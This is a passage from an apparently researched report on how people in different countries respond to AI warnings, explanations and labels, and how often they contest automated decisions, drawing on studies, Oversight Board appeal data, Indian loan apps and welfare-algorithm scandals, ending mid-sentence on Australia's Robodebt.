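A confident answer from GPT-4o was nearly 1.6 times as likely to mislead in Japanese as in English, both because GPT-4o was wrong more often when it sounded confident in Japanese and because people were more likely to believe those answers.

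The most important result for warnings is that the same people relied on the AI more when it hedged in Japanese than when it hedged in English. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers routinely use expressions such as "I think" and "maybe", so a listener learns less from hearing one.

A hedge is weaker evidence of uncertainty in a language whose speakers often hedge when they are sure. Suppose, using invented figures, that English speakers hedge 10% of the time when they are sure and 60% when they are unsure, while Japanese speakers hedge 50% of the time when sure and 80% when unsure. If speakers are sure half the time, a hedge in English means an 86% chance that the speaker is unsure, compared with 62% in Japanese. A Japanese reader who pays less attention to the hedge is reading it correctly by the standards of the language. A bank would be wrong to translate an English warning word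 for word and expect the same caution.

Literal translation can change the strength of a phrase between European languages too. Raters classed "It is likely" as moderate in English but its German counterpart, "Es ist wahrscheinlich", as weak.

Each person answered in two languages, so the language on the screen affected the Japanese result, and differences in personality or nationality cannot explain it. A bank that sorted its staff by nationality would miss this effect, since the same officer in Tokyo might react differently to the English and Japanese versions of one warning. French speakers, however, reacted to confident phrases about equally in French and in English. The gap between 55% and 66% in the table therefore mostly reflects who took part, because the English figure is an average over all three bilingual groups.

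Rathi and colleagues conclude that extra hedging in Japanese does not reduce the danger, but their risk measure is not enough to establish this. It covers only answers that sound confident, and GPT-4o gave fewer of those in Japanese. If we roughly adjust for this, people would accept about three confident wrong answers out of every 100 GPT-4o answers in English, five in German and at most five in Japanese. By this count, Japanese is no worse than German. But the count leaves out wrong answers that the AI hedged, and Japanese speakers were also more willing to accept those.

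Some of the differences between languages also come from the AI. GPT-4o answered 81% of the questions correctly in English but only 76–78% in the other languages, so more of its answers in those languages could be confidently wrong. When asked to express its confidence, it did so in 29% of its English answers, 23% of its Mandarin ones and 77% of its Japanese ones, so the languages are not strictly comparable.

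The participants were bilingual people working on a paid research website. They never saw a complete answer, and they lost nothing by looking the answer up. The study is good evidence that a hedge can have less effect in another language, but weak evidence about how often a Japanese customer would act on a wrong answer from a bank's chatbot.

### Friendly chatbots in ten countries

A chatbot that has a name, uses emojis and asks about your day may seem more dependable than the warning beneath its answers suggests. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* tested such cues in two experiments.

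In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Two hundred were from the United States and 100 were from each of the other countries. The researchers told everyone that they were talking to an AI. Knowing this evidently did not stop most of them from attributing human qualities to it, as almost 68% rated it as at least somewhat humanlike and 75% rated it as conscious. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave it an average of 3.98 out of 5 for being humanlike, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

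The second experiment had 2,400 participants, 400 in each of six countries. The researchers varied the chatbot's design separately from its manner. Design features included a human name, an informal style and replies that arrived at uneven speeds, while the manner was either factual or warm and curious about the user. Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards.

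On average, people entrusted the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions of the chatbot, although they sent more messages to the most humanlike one. But people in Brazil and Japan reacted in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. Brazilians reported more trust, became more engaged, and were more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version that combined the humanlike design with the factual manner lowered trust and made people less inclined to use AI again.

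The chatbot version designed to be most humanlike seemed significantly more humanlike than the plainest one only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. In Japan, India and Egypt the difference could have been due to chance, although the paper's summary describes the increase as reliable across all the countries. The results therefore don't establish that Brazilians like humanlike machines and the Japanese don't. Something about the design may have put Japanese participants off without making the chatbot seem more human to them. The experiment also didn't test whether people catch errors.

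### Prompts and tips about news

Researchers have run much larger cross-national experiments on news than on AI advice. Arechar and colleagues recruited 34,286 social media users in 16 countries and showed each of them ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19, drawn at random from a common set. Some people judged whether the headlines were accurate. The rest were randomly assigned to three groups and said how likely they were to share the headlines. One group first rated the accuracy of a single unrelated headline, to prompt them to think about accuracy. Another first read four short tips on spotting false news, and the third did neither.

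The researchers measured how much more willing people were to share true headlines than false ones. The prompt widened this gap by an average of 0.17 on their scale, and the tips by 0.08. The prompt's effect varied considerably between countries, and chance probably accounts for only about a quarter of that variation. The effect of the tips did not vary detectably. People in every country rated the tips as more helpful than the prompt, although the prompt was about twice as effective on average, so asking staff abroad which warning they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

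The prompt could help only people who were able to recognise a false headline, so it could do less in countries where fewer people could. Participants in India, for example, believed false headlines more than twice as much as those in Britain. The prompt worked best where people were much better at judging headlines than at choosing which to share. Across the 16 countries, the size of this gap and the size of the prompt's effect had a correlation of 0.76.

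The prompt also worked less well in countries with higher power distance. Arechar and colleagues attribute this to there being less inattention in those countries for the prompt to correct. If they are right, the result doesn't show that deferential people ignore such messages.

A bank could measure how much accuracy its officers lose by following wrong AI advice. It would compare how often they reach the right decision with and without the AI, using files on which the AI is wrong. In the American meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants were right 49% of the time without the AI and 8% with it when the AI was wrong, so there was a lot of lost accuracy for a reminder to recover. If officers in another country got only 15% of such files right by themselves, a reminder could achieve little, and they would need better evidence about the applicants.

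### When a warning makes people doubt the truth

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested whether fact-checks, tips and news coverage of misinformation have the side effect of making people more sceptical. They studied 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page and then rated the accuracy of true and false statements.

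Many of the messages made people doubt true statements as well as false ones. In the United States, fact-checks that focused on who had made a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and belief in true ones by 0.11. In Poland, fact-checks that focused on the claim itself lowered belief in false and true statements by 0.29 and 0.16 points, respectively. Only the fact-checks in the United States clearly improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones. One type of news coverage made Polish participants worse at this.

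In Hong Kong, none of the messages had a statistically significant effect, though the estimated effects were in similar directions. Hoes and colleagues suggest that stable political opinions there may have limited the influence of the messages. But only 9% of the Hong Kong sample was 55 or older, compared with about a third in the other two places, and younger people may already have known the advice. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

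The ordinary tips for spotting false news, however, which resemble those that Arechar and colleagues used, did not significantly increase doubt about true statements in either the United States or Poland. The benefits may be brief, because both the good and the bad effects had disappeared when Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later.

A warning about AI advice can also lead officers to reject correct scores, and this risk grows as systems improve, because more of the scores the warning makes them doubt are correct.

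A design can also work abroad and fail in the United States. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested a fact-checking chatbot in three countries, including the United States and Singapore. The United States was the only one where people's reported willingness to share misinformation did not change. The Americans took part around a national election, when opinions may have been harder to shift, so the difference could be due to the timing rather than the country.

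### What labels mean, and what missing labels imply

Labels on AI-generated content can fail as warnings when people in different countries understand the same term differently. Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* reports a survey of more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each person received one of nine terms and decided which of 20 kinds of content it described. People in all five countries understood "AI generated" to mean content made with AI. But while "artificial" suggested automation to speakers of English, Spanish and Portuguese, Chinese speakers associated it with human involvement. A regulator who chose that word could tell Chinese readers roughly the opposite of what was intended.

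A label that people understand can still mislead them about accuracy. In a study of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that labeling headlines as AI-generated made people doubt them whether they were true or false. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people that used posts in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo. There, the label made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. The label didn't help people tell true from false in either experiment, but the experiments used different content, so they don't show that Chinese and Western readers react differently.

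Labelling some content also affects whether people believe unlabelled content. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI-generated or altered images. Two-thirds of the participants saw labels on three of those six images. The labels made people less likely to believe that the events shown had happened, by 0.27 standard deviations. They also made the unlabelled images more believable, by about a fifth as much.

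If a bank flags only the scores that its system rates as uncertain, officers may take the absence of a flag as approval. This resembles the American finding that people read a plain answer as a confident one. It is harmless if the system flags the scores that are likely to be wrong. But a system trained on borrowers in one country may give wrong scores with high confidence to borrowers in another, and the missing flags would make those errors harder to catch.

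Believing a label may not change what people do. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans and found them equally persuasive with and without a label. Labels are spreading whether or not they affect behaviour. China has required them on AI-generated content since September 2025, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues.

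### How much to borrow from news and computer security

Computer security research is a weak guide to whether people in Kenya or Indonesia heed warnings as often as Americans do, because it too has relied on Western participants. *Is Security Human Factors Research Skewed Towards Western Ideas and Habits?* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a review by Hasegawa, Inoue and Akiyama that found a stronger Western skew in studies of privacy and security than in research on how people use computers generally. Browsers could provide evidence from more countries, since they show the same warnings around the world and could record how many people click past them.

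Research on news should be a fairly good guide to whether loan officers will understand the wording of a bank's warnings, but it is a weaker guide to whether they will notice them. A Chinese reader who misunderstands "artificial" on a photograph will probably misunderstand it on a credit score. But participants in the news experiments saw a message once or twice, while a loan officer sees it all day for months.

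Belief is even harder to predict. People scrolling through headlines often already have opinions, but people usually ask a machine for advice because they don't know the answer.

The last step, acting on the warning, transfers least well to other countries. People risk nothing by saying they would not share a headline, whereas a loan officer may face consequences for overruling a score. A warning could succeed at the first three steps in every country and still change decisions only in the branches where officers are free to act on it.

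## Whether people in different countries want the same explanations

Unlike a general warning, an explanation gives a loan officer a reason to check against the applicant's file. In the drone experiment, showing students the reason for a detour also largely closed the gap between countries. But Peters and Carman doubt that people in different countries can use the same kind of reason. If they can't, a bank can't assume that one good explanation screen will work in all its branches.

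### The argument from cultural styles

Peters and Carman start from the finding that people in individualist societies tend to explain behaviour by inner causes, such as beliefs, while people in collectivist societies more often cite outer ones, such as norms and circumstances. Popular AI explanations cite inner causes, and many describe the system as if it had a mind, with phrases such as "ShapeBot knows". Some AI researchers recommend this style because they think people expect it and find it short and easy to follow. Peters and Carman object that these researchers never asked whether people in every culture expect it.

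A refused loan can illustrate the two styles. It also shows that the argument is ambiguous, because a bank could explain either why the system refused the loan or why the applicant might not repay it.

| Invented examples | Inner causes | Outer causes |
|---|---|---|
| Why the system refused | "The system is 80% confident that you would miss payments. It gave most weight to your short work history and your other debts." | "The bank's rules require a refusal when most past borrowers with a similar record missed payments." |
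| Why the applicant might not repay | "You are careless with money." | "Work in your trade is seasonal, and rents in your town are rising." |

Peters and Carman's proposal concerns the first row, but the psychologists they cite studied how people explain other people's conduct, which is closer to the second. An ordinary credit explanation mixes the two, because it cites factors inside the system, such as debts and work history, that are largely the applicant's circumstances. A reader who looks for outer causes might be satisfied with it.

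Changing the style of an explanation can also remove information. Peters and Carman quote a typical explanation that includes how confident the system is. Their alternative, which they offer only as an example for researchers to test, leaves out the confidence and says the answer "will be correct" because the system's task is to find the most likely result. A loan officer needs to know when a score is doubtful, so a bank that adopted this wording could make oversight worse even if officers preferred it.

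### Whether the habits are current and extend to machines

The four works that Peters and Carman cite for the basic contrast between countries date from 1984 to 1998, and societies have changed since then. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) used the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey, to score countries, with higher scores meaning more individualist values. Japan scored 4.07, Germany 3.38, India 2.08 and Nigeria 1.94. Japanese respondents were relatively accepting of divorce and not very religious.

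Three leading AI models nevertheless gave advice that treated Japan as more collectivist than the survey suggests, perhaps because they had learned an older stereotype from their training data. A bank that asked such a model to adapt its loan explanations for Japan might get the same stereotype. The survey scores measure values, not how people explain behaviour, so they don't refute the psychological findings, but they are a reason not to choose explanations based on old classifications of countries.

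The evidence on whether these habits extend to machines is only indirect. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, people in India found a chatbot more humanlike than people in South Korea did, although psychologists have classed both countries as collectivist. If people explain a machine's behavior as they would a person's only when the machine seems human, the habits would extend to AI more in India than in South Korea. People in countries culturally further from the United States also wanted AI to be more humanlike. This fits poorly with the idea that phrases like "ShapeBot knows" would put off non-Western users, though the participants were not reading the reasons for a decision.

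Preferences also vary widely within a single group. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), 77 of about 700 participants commented on health explanations that compared them with something or someone else. Some wanted the AI to "focus on themselves" because everyone's circumstances differ, while others liked certain comparisons. These participants would also disagree about Peters and Carman's suggestion of telling users what suited most people at their level. A bank that picked one style of explanation for each country would therefore disappoint many customers everywhere.

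### Liking an explanation and catching an error

Even if people in different countries do prefer different explanations, this matters for oversight only if they catch more errors with the ones they prefer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that listed important factors, explanations that showed examples, and explanations that did both. Examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw examples relied more on wrong advice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes the same danger for both rule-based and example-based explanations.

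These results raise a problem for the proposal to adapt explanations, because the alternatives that Peters and Carman suggest refer to rules, similar past cases or other users. Telling a loan officer that most similar borrowers missed payments could make a wrong score more convincing. Researchers would have to test this with wrong scores in several countries, since the harm might be larger where such reasons seem more natural to people.

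Peters and Carman cite evidence that people from East Asia prefer more detailed explanations than Westerners do. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada tested explanations of different lengths, written in Japanese, in a task where people chose a route. Participants accepted the AI's suggestion more often after explanations of 300 or 1,000 characters than after one of 50. But the experiment did not compare Japan with another country. The choice of route was also a matter of taste, so greater acceptance did not mean better decisions. In one experiment covered by the review, people with more information did no better at their task than people with less.

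### One technical sentence in 20 countries

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,921 people in 20 countries, including Armenia, Cameroon, India, Japan and the United States. Each participant read 12 short scenarios about algorithms. Six had low stakes, such as recommending a restaurant, and six had high stakes, such as selecting job candidates or deciding which patients get care first. A sentence explaining how the algorithm worked appeared in the low-stakes scenarios for some participants and in the high-stakes scenarios for the others. All participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust and recommend each algorithm, and answered 14 questions about statistics.

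The added sentence made no overall difference to trust. People who knew more about statistics trusted algorithms more when the stakes were low and less when they were high. For a young woman with little knowledge of AI, for example, the researchers' model predicted a trust rating of about 1.5 in high-stakes cases if she knew little about statistics and 0.9 if she knew a lot. The researchers think that people who understand statistics realise that an algorithm can be accurate on average and still fail in an individual case. Such scepticism could help a loan officer catch errors, but the experiment didn't test this because it contained no errors.

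The study by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues is weak evidence that explanations fail to build trust, because the sentence it used as an explanation explained very little. In the hiring scenario, participants read that the software used "clustering statistical techniques" and had shown high predictability, but not why it chose any candidate. The sentence made a difference only to people with high statistical literacy, who trusted low-stakes algorithms less when it was missing. The researchers accept that the jargon may have been too hard for many participants.

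The experiment also can't show whether people in different countries respond differently to explanations. The main analysis allowed average trust to differ between countries but assumed that the sentence had the same effect in all of them. If it had raised trust in India and lowered it in Japan, the two effects could have cancelled out. When the researchers analysed each country separately, the stakes, familiarity with AI and statistical literacy were the most important predictors, so a large hidden effect is unlikely in the bigger samples. But the Turkish sample had only 13 people and the Colombian one 24, compared with 326 from the United States. The researchers also recruited everyone through social media.

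### Three things people may want from an explanation

A survey question about whether AI should be explainable may not distinguish between the different things people want from an explanation. Someone who has been refused a loan may want to understand how the system reached its score. They may also want to see that the decision was legitimate, meaning that the bank followed a fair procedure and had good grounds to use the system. Or they may want to know what to do next. Telling them to pay off their credit card and apply again in six months would meet only the last of these wants.

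People can also use the same word to ask for different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed how 1,500 English speakers in 75 countries said an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion and some even wanted unpopular views. The paper also cites research on AI in education in which Nigerians took "accessibility" to mean good output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation. People in two countries could likewise ask for "explanations" equally often but want different things.

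Legitimacy has the most cross-national evidence, although most of it measures trust or acceptance. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* tested public reactions to a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, and found that explaining the decision increased trust. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, found the same. Making the algorithm accessible to outsiders increased trust only in the replication. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* page, part of a public record of replications, therefore lists the outcome as mixed but presents the main result as a sign that explanations can build trust across cultures, although two experiments are a small basis for that conclusion.

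*Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) surveyed nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about systems used in areas such as finance, health and employment. A non-technical explanation made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions to the systems, mainly by improving their attitudes and less by changing their beliefs about the systems. The samples are unusually good, but all three countries are Western. The result also suggests a risk for oversight, because an applicant who feels better about a refusal without understanding it may be less likely to notice that it is wrong.

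The experiment closest to Peters and Carman's argument is Said, Kang and Potinteu's *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, which compared Germany with South Korea. In it, 297 people evaluated a chatbot that provided varying contextual information. Koreans trusted the chatbot more overall, and people's reactions depended on a combination of country, topic and type of explanation. If the cultural argument is right, context should help Koreans more than Germans, and an interaction between three factors does not by itself confirm that. Chance could also have produced some of the pattern, because the 297 people were spread over two countries and several topics.

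Trust is an incomplete measure of legitimacy, since people can trust a decision that the bank or agency had no good grounds to make. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* argues that the usual ways of explaining government algorithms promise to empower people but leave them dependent on others. Pamuk prefers explanations that help the public scrutinise how officials use their power. A welfare office might then have to explain why it uses a fraud detection system at all, as well as why the system flagged a particular family. The experiments on refused visas and public attitudes did not test whether people in different countries want this kind of explanation.

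When people want to know what to do next, designers usually offer a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their monthly debt payments had been $200 lower. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a loan task in which people who saw counterfactuals understood the AI's information less well than people who got AI advice without an explanation. They also understood the explanations less well than people who saw a list of factors. However, the participants were assessing other people's applications, and a refused applicant has more use for a counterfactual than a loan officer does.

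None of the cross-national experiments measured whether people knew what to do next after getting an explanation. That could depend more on a country's economy than on its culture. Advice to hold a registered job for two years may help an applicant in Munich but is of little use to a street trader in Lagos who has no prospect of getting one.

### Explanations for people with little schooling

Researchers have the least evidence on whether people with the least education understand AI explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), a review, found no research on how to present AI explanations to people with low literacy. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues have since studied a similar group in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (2024). They worked with 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, one of India's poorest states.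 All were women, 28 had at most a high school education, and most had never heard of AI.

The researchers gave them a mock-up of an app that diagnoses jaundice in newborn babies. Each woman photographed a doll coloured yellow. The app then showed a diagnosis the researchers had chosen in advance and two visual explanations in Hindi. These were simplified versions of LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that highlight the parts of an image that count for or against a prediction. The team replaced the usual red in the highlighting because local health messages use red to signal danger.

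All the women struggled with the explanations. They thought the highlighted areas were the parts of the baby that had jaundice, when the highlighting was meant to show which parts had influenced the app. Some thought that a row of pictures labelled with different severities showed one baby getting sicker. The women knew that jaundice affects the whole body, but the explanations temporarily overrode this knowledge, and while discussing the pictures they said that some parts had more jaundice than others.

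Most of the women already trusted the app highly, and the explanations reinforced their trust. One said that "a machine can never be wrong". When an explanation conflicted with their intuition, they doubted their own knowledge of jaundice instead of the app. Explanations are supposed to help people catch the machine's mistakes, but these may have made that less likely. Okolo and colleagues did not measure how often the women would have accepted a wrong diagnosis.

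The women still wanted the explanations, for reasons that fall under more than one of the three wants. They hoped to learn more about diagnosis and to show families that the app did not decide at random, so that people would trust both the app and the health worker. One woman found both versions so confusing that she advised removing them unless the team could make them understandable. Asking these women only whether they wanted explanations would have shown strong support for a design that none of them could use properly.

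Some of the women explained the app's diagnosis by the baby's condition, for example by saying that the doll looked cranky. This may be because someone who has never heard of AI has little besides the patient on which to base an explanation, which is a simpler reading than a collectivist preference for external causes. The women compared the app to a thermometer, which they also use without knowing how it works.

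Knowledge of AI may affect professionals similarly. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), explanations significantly improved human resources managers' ratings of a recruiting tool only if the managers had at least moderate AI literacy. But the difference between groups was small. Ratings rose by 0.2–0.3 points among managers with low literacy and 0.3–0.4 among those with high literacy.

Translation alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because the Indian health workers misread explanations that were already in Hindi. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) sensibly proposes giving patients in sub-Saharan Africa a plain account, in their own language, of what an AI system found and why, but such an account could still be misread. A longer account may not help either, because many of the Indian workers are short of time. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) suggests that fatigue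 and the burden of digital reporting may affect how Indian health workers respond to new tools.

The research in Uttar Pradesh had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of culture from those of schooling. Researchers could show the same explanations to Indian university graduates and to Americans with little schooling or experience of AI. If the Americans misread the pictures as often as the health workers did, and the Indian graduates rarely did, schooling would be the more likely cause. The researchers would also need to show each group some wrong diagnoses, with and without the explanation, and count how many each group caught.

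## Who contests machine decisions, and what stops the others

An explanation may show a refused applicant that the bank made a mistake, but the refusal stands unless the applicant disputes it. People in some countries dispute decisions far more often than people in others, either because they are more willing to challenge an institution or because they find it easier.

### Appeals to Meta's Oversight Board

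Users who think Meta was wrong to remove a post from Facebook or Instagram can appeal to the company. If that fails, they can appeal to the Oversight Board, an independent panel whose rulings on individual posts Meta has promised to follow. Users everywhere have the same panel, so researchers can use its caseload to compare how often people in different regions contest decisions.

The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* counts 1,152,181 cases between October 2020 and December 2021, all but 47 of them from users. Nearly half came from the United States and Canada. The Board's *2023 Annual Report* and *2024 Annual Report* show that this share has since fallen.

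| Share of cases by region | Oct 2020–Dec 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 49.4% | 38% | 33% |
| Europe | 19.8% | 26% | 25% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 14.1% | 12% | 12% |
| Asia Pacific and Oceania | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3.7% | 5% | 6% |
| Central and South Asia | 2.4% | 5% | 7% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.7% | 2% | 3% |
| Total cases | 1,152,181 | 398,597 | 558,235 |

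The regional shares of appeals are still far from the regional shares of users. In December 2023, Facebook had 272 million monthly users in the United States and Canada, 408 million in Europe, 1,367 million in Asia-Pacific and 1,018 million elsewhere, according to Zacks' *Meta Platforms (META)* (2024), a page for investors. Dividing the 2023 appeals by these numbers gives about 560 appeals per million users in the United States and Canada, 250 in Europe, 50 in Asia-Pacific and 75 elsewhere.

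These rates are rough because Meta and the Board draw their regions differently, about a fifth of the appeals concerned Instagram, and one person can appeal many times. But these problems can't account for the whole elevenfold gap between North America and Asia. Europeans also appealed less than half as often as North Americans, so the difference is not simply between the West and everyone else.

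India stands out most because it has many Facebook users but its region sends relatively few appeals. All of Central and South Asia sent about 39,000 appeals in 2024, compared with about 184,000 from the United States and Canada. Yet Facebook's audience in India alone was 403.4 million in October 2025, about twice the 197.6 million in the United States (Mumanyi, *Top 15 countries by Facebook audience size, as of October 2025*, 2026).

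The Oversight Board believes Meta makes more mistakes outside the West, which would mean that fewer mistakes don't explain the lower appeal rates there. It has reason to think that users in Asia, Africa and the Middle East have more problems with Meta's platforms than others do, and it has questioned whether Meta spends enough on moderating languages other than English. If Meta does make more mistakes there, the share of wrong decisions that people contest differs between regions by even more than the appeal rates suggest.

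The appeals concern decisions by people as well as machines, and the two are often mixed. When a human reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removes every copy it finds. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, gives the example of a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. A reviewer wrongly judged that the cartoon broke the rules, and the software then removed copies of it. The regional figures are therefore evidence about contesting a company's decisions in general, and only partly about contesting a machine's.

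The Board's explanation for the imbalance is that many users outside North America and Europe may not know they can appeal. In 2021, some also could not read the rule they had supposedly broken, because Meta had not translated its rules into all its users' languages. By the time of its 2023 report, Meta had translated them into more than 20 further languages, spoken by over a billion people.

Convenience also affects whether people appeal. Appeals to the Board rose by 64% between the second and third quarters of 2021, from about 207,000 to 339,000. The Board thinks this was probably because its own profile had risen and Facebook had improved the way people appeal in its mobile app. People's attitudes to authority are unlikely to have changed enough in three months to explain the increase.

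For 2024 the Board planned to advertise to users in specific countries and hold events in Asia, Africa and South America. Appeals from Central and South Asia roughly doubled that year, while those from the United States and Canada grew by about a fifth. This is what one would expect if people had not been appealing because they didn't know they could. But the Board did not choose the countries at random, and 2024 also had many elections, which may have given people more posts to dispute.

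### When an appeal is worth the trouble

A simple model helps to separate unwillingness from obstacles. Someone who knows about a decision, and knows that they can dispute it, appeals if

perceived chance of success × gain from winning > cost of appealing

To contest a decision, a person may have to give up time and wages, pay fares, and risk annoying the people who decide. Whether they try also depends on their perceived chance of success, which may be far from the real one. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses the same loan to two people in different countries, and both are equally willing to complain.

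| Invented figures | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from winning | $300 | $300 |
| Perceived chance of success | 40% | 10% |
| Chance × gain | $120 | $30 |
| Cost of appealing | $40 (an hour online) | $60 (a day's wages and a bus fare) |
| Appeals? | Yes | No |

Either applicant would act as the other does if they were in the other's position. In this model, if the bank put its appeal form online and cut applicant B's cost to $40, B would still not appeal, because the expected gain is only $30. B would appeal even at the old cost if B came to believe that the bank takes complaints seriously and put the chance of success at 40%.

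The model can include willingness by adding to the left-hand side what objecting is worth to someone apart from the result. This amount is positive for a person who enjoys standing up to a bank and negative for one who finds it shameful. A society with high power distance might have more people who find it shameful. Applicant B would object if the satisfaction of doing so were worth more than $30.

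The Board's caseload suggests that this extra amount can matter. By the end of 2021 the Board had published 20 decisions. Sixteen of them began with a user's appeal, and the Board sided with the user in 12. Meta also admitted a mistake in 51 of the 130 cases the Board shortlisted. Even if these two groups do not overlap, that makes 63 corrections, or fewer than one for every 18,000 appeals.

At those odds, if a user values the effort of filing an appeal at ten cents, appealing is worthwhile only if the restored post is worth more than $1,800 to them, and few posts are. Users still filed over a million appeals, so they must have greatly overestimated their chances or wanted to object whatever the outcome. North Americans might be more likely to do either, and the regional figures can't rule that out.

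People outside North America and Europe sent about 31% of the appeals, but more than half of the 278 cases that the Board's selection committee considered came from their regions. An appeal from those regions was therefore at least twice as likely to reach the committee as one from North America or Europe. Hardly any users can have known this, so the better odds can have encouraged very few of them to appeal.

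Appealing to Meta takes less persistence than appealing to the Oversight Board, and far more people do it. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its rules on hateful conduct. The Board received at most about 90,000 appeals about the same rules in all of 2024. If February was typical, only about one in a thousand of these disputes reached the Board. Some users didn't need to go further because Meta had restored their posts, but many others must have given up or never learned that they could appeal to the Board.

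A company can also reduce complaints by offering people an easier alternative to appealing. Since early 2025, Meta has let users who break a minor rule for the first time either appeal or avoid a mark against their account by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million people began the exercise over three months. The exercise may well teach people the rules, but someone Meta has wrongly accused can also choose it because it is a surer way to keep a clean record. Meta's mistake then doesn't appear in the count of appeals.

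### Borrowers in India

The model depends on people knowing that a decision has gone against them and whom to ask about it. Experts told Sambasivan and colleagues that people in India often don't know this. One said that people whose welfare payments had stopped "don't know who to go to to fix the problem". Local officials and front-line workers used to help poor communities sort out such problems, but many of the experts said that AI systems had removed these helpers. Replacing a clerk with software can therefore make it harder to appeal, even if the formal right to appeal stays the same.

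Companies that offered a way to complain had not always adapted it for India, and their staff sometimes ignored an incident until an activist contacted them directly. Complaining could also be degrading, which gives people who hear about it good reason to keep quiet. When one interviewee reported an assault in a taxi to a ride-hailing company, staff responded with hostile questions about the person's clothing.

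People refused by instant-loan apps can struggle to find anything to dispute. These apps lend small sums within minutes, often to people with no credit history. Sambasivan and colleagues describe apps that assess borrowers using their text messages, calls and contacts. In popular ones, phoning parents daily, having more than 58 contacts or playing car-racing games counted in a borrower's favour. A refused borrower is unlikely to guess that the number of contacts mattered, and couldn't easily argue that it shouldn't have.

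According to one of the experts, some women who believed that credit scoring was biased against women took out loans in the names of male relatives and repaid them. No appeals office would have a record that these women thought the scoring was wrong. The lender also got no evidence that women repay their loans, so the workaround could preserve the bias it avoided.

Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, most of whom had no experience as borrowers to report. For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, Ramesh, Kameswaran and colleagues (2022) spoke to 29 financially stressed users of instant-loan apps in India. Many felt indebted to the apps for what they saw as a boon. They accepted harsh terms and high fees, and some carried on despite harassment. When things went wrong, they tended to blame themselves instead of the lender.

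This is the best evidence here that unwillingness is part of the explanation, and it fits the self-blame that Kapania and colleagues found among Indian AI users. But gratitude to a lender may come from having no other source of money. A borrower who will need another loan next month risks a great deal by quarrelling with the only company that offers one. The research had no comparison group of borrowers with other lenders, so it cannot show how much of the gratitude comes from this dependence.

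### Welfare errors in Telangana, Australia and the Netherlands

Three welfare scandals allow a comparison between India and two rich democracies. The first involves Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to combine government records and judge who qualifies for benefits. Al Jazeera reported in *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024) that the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food ration cards between 2014 and 2019 without notice. One widow lost her subsidised food because the system recorded her late husband, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner, apparently confusing him with a man with a similar name.

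People who lost their cards had to prove that they were entitled to them, and officials often believed the system even when they had proof. Every term in the model therefore discouraged an appeal except the gain, which was enough food to live on. An activist eventually took the matter to India's Supreme Court, which in 2022 ordered the state to recheck cancelled cards in person. Al Jazeera reported that the checks found at least 7.5% of the cancellations to be wrong.

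From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six. Averaging makes it look as if they earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when they correctly reported earning nothing, so the scheme would calculate that they owed money.

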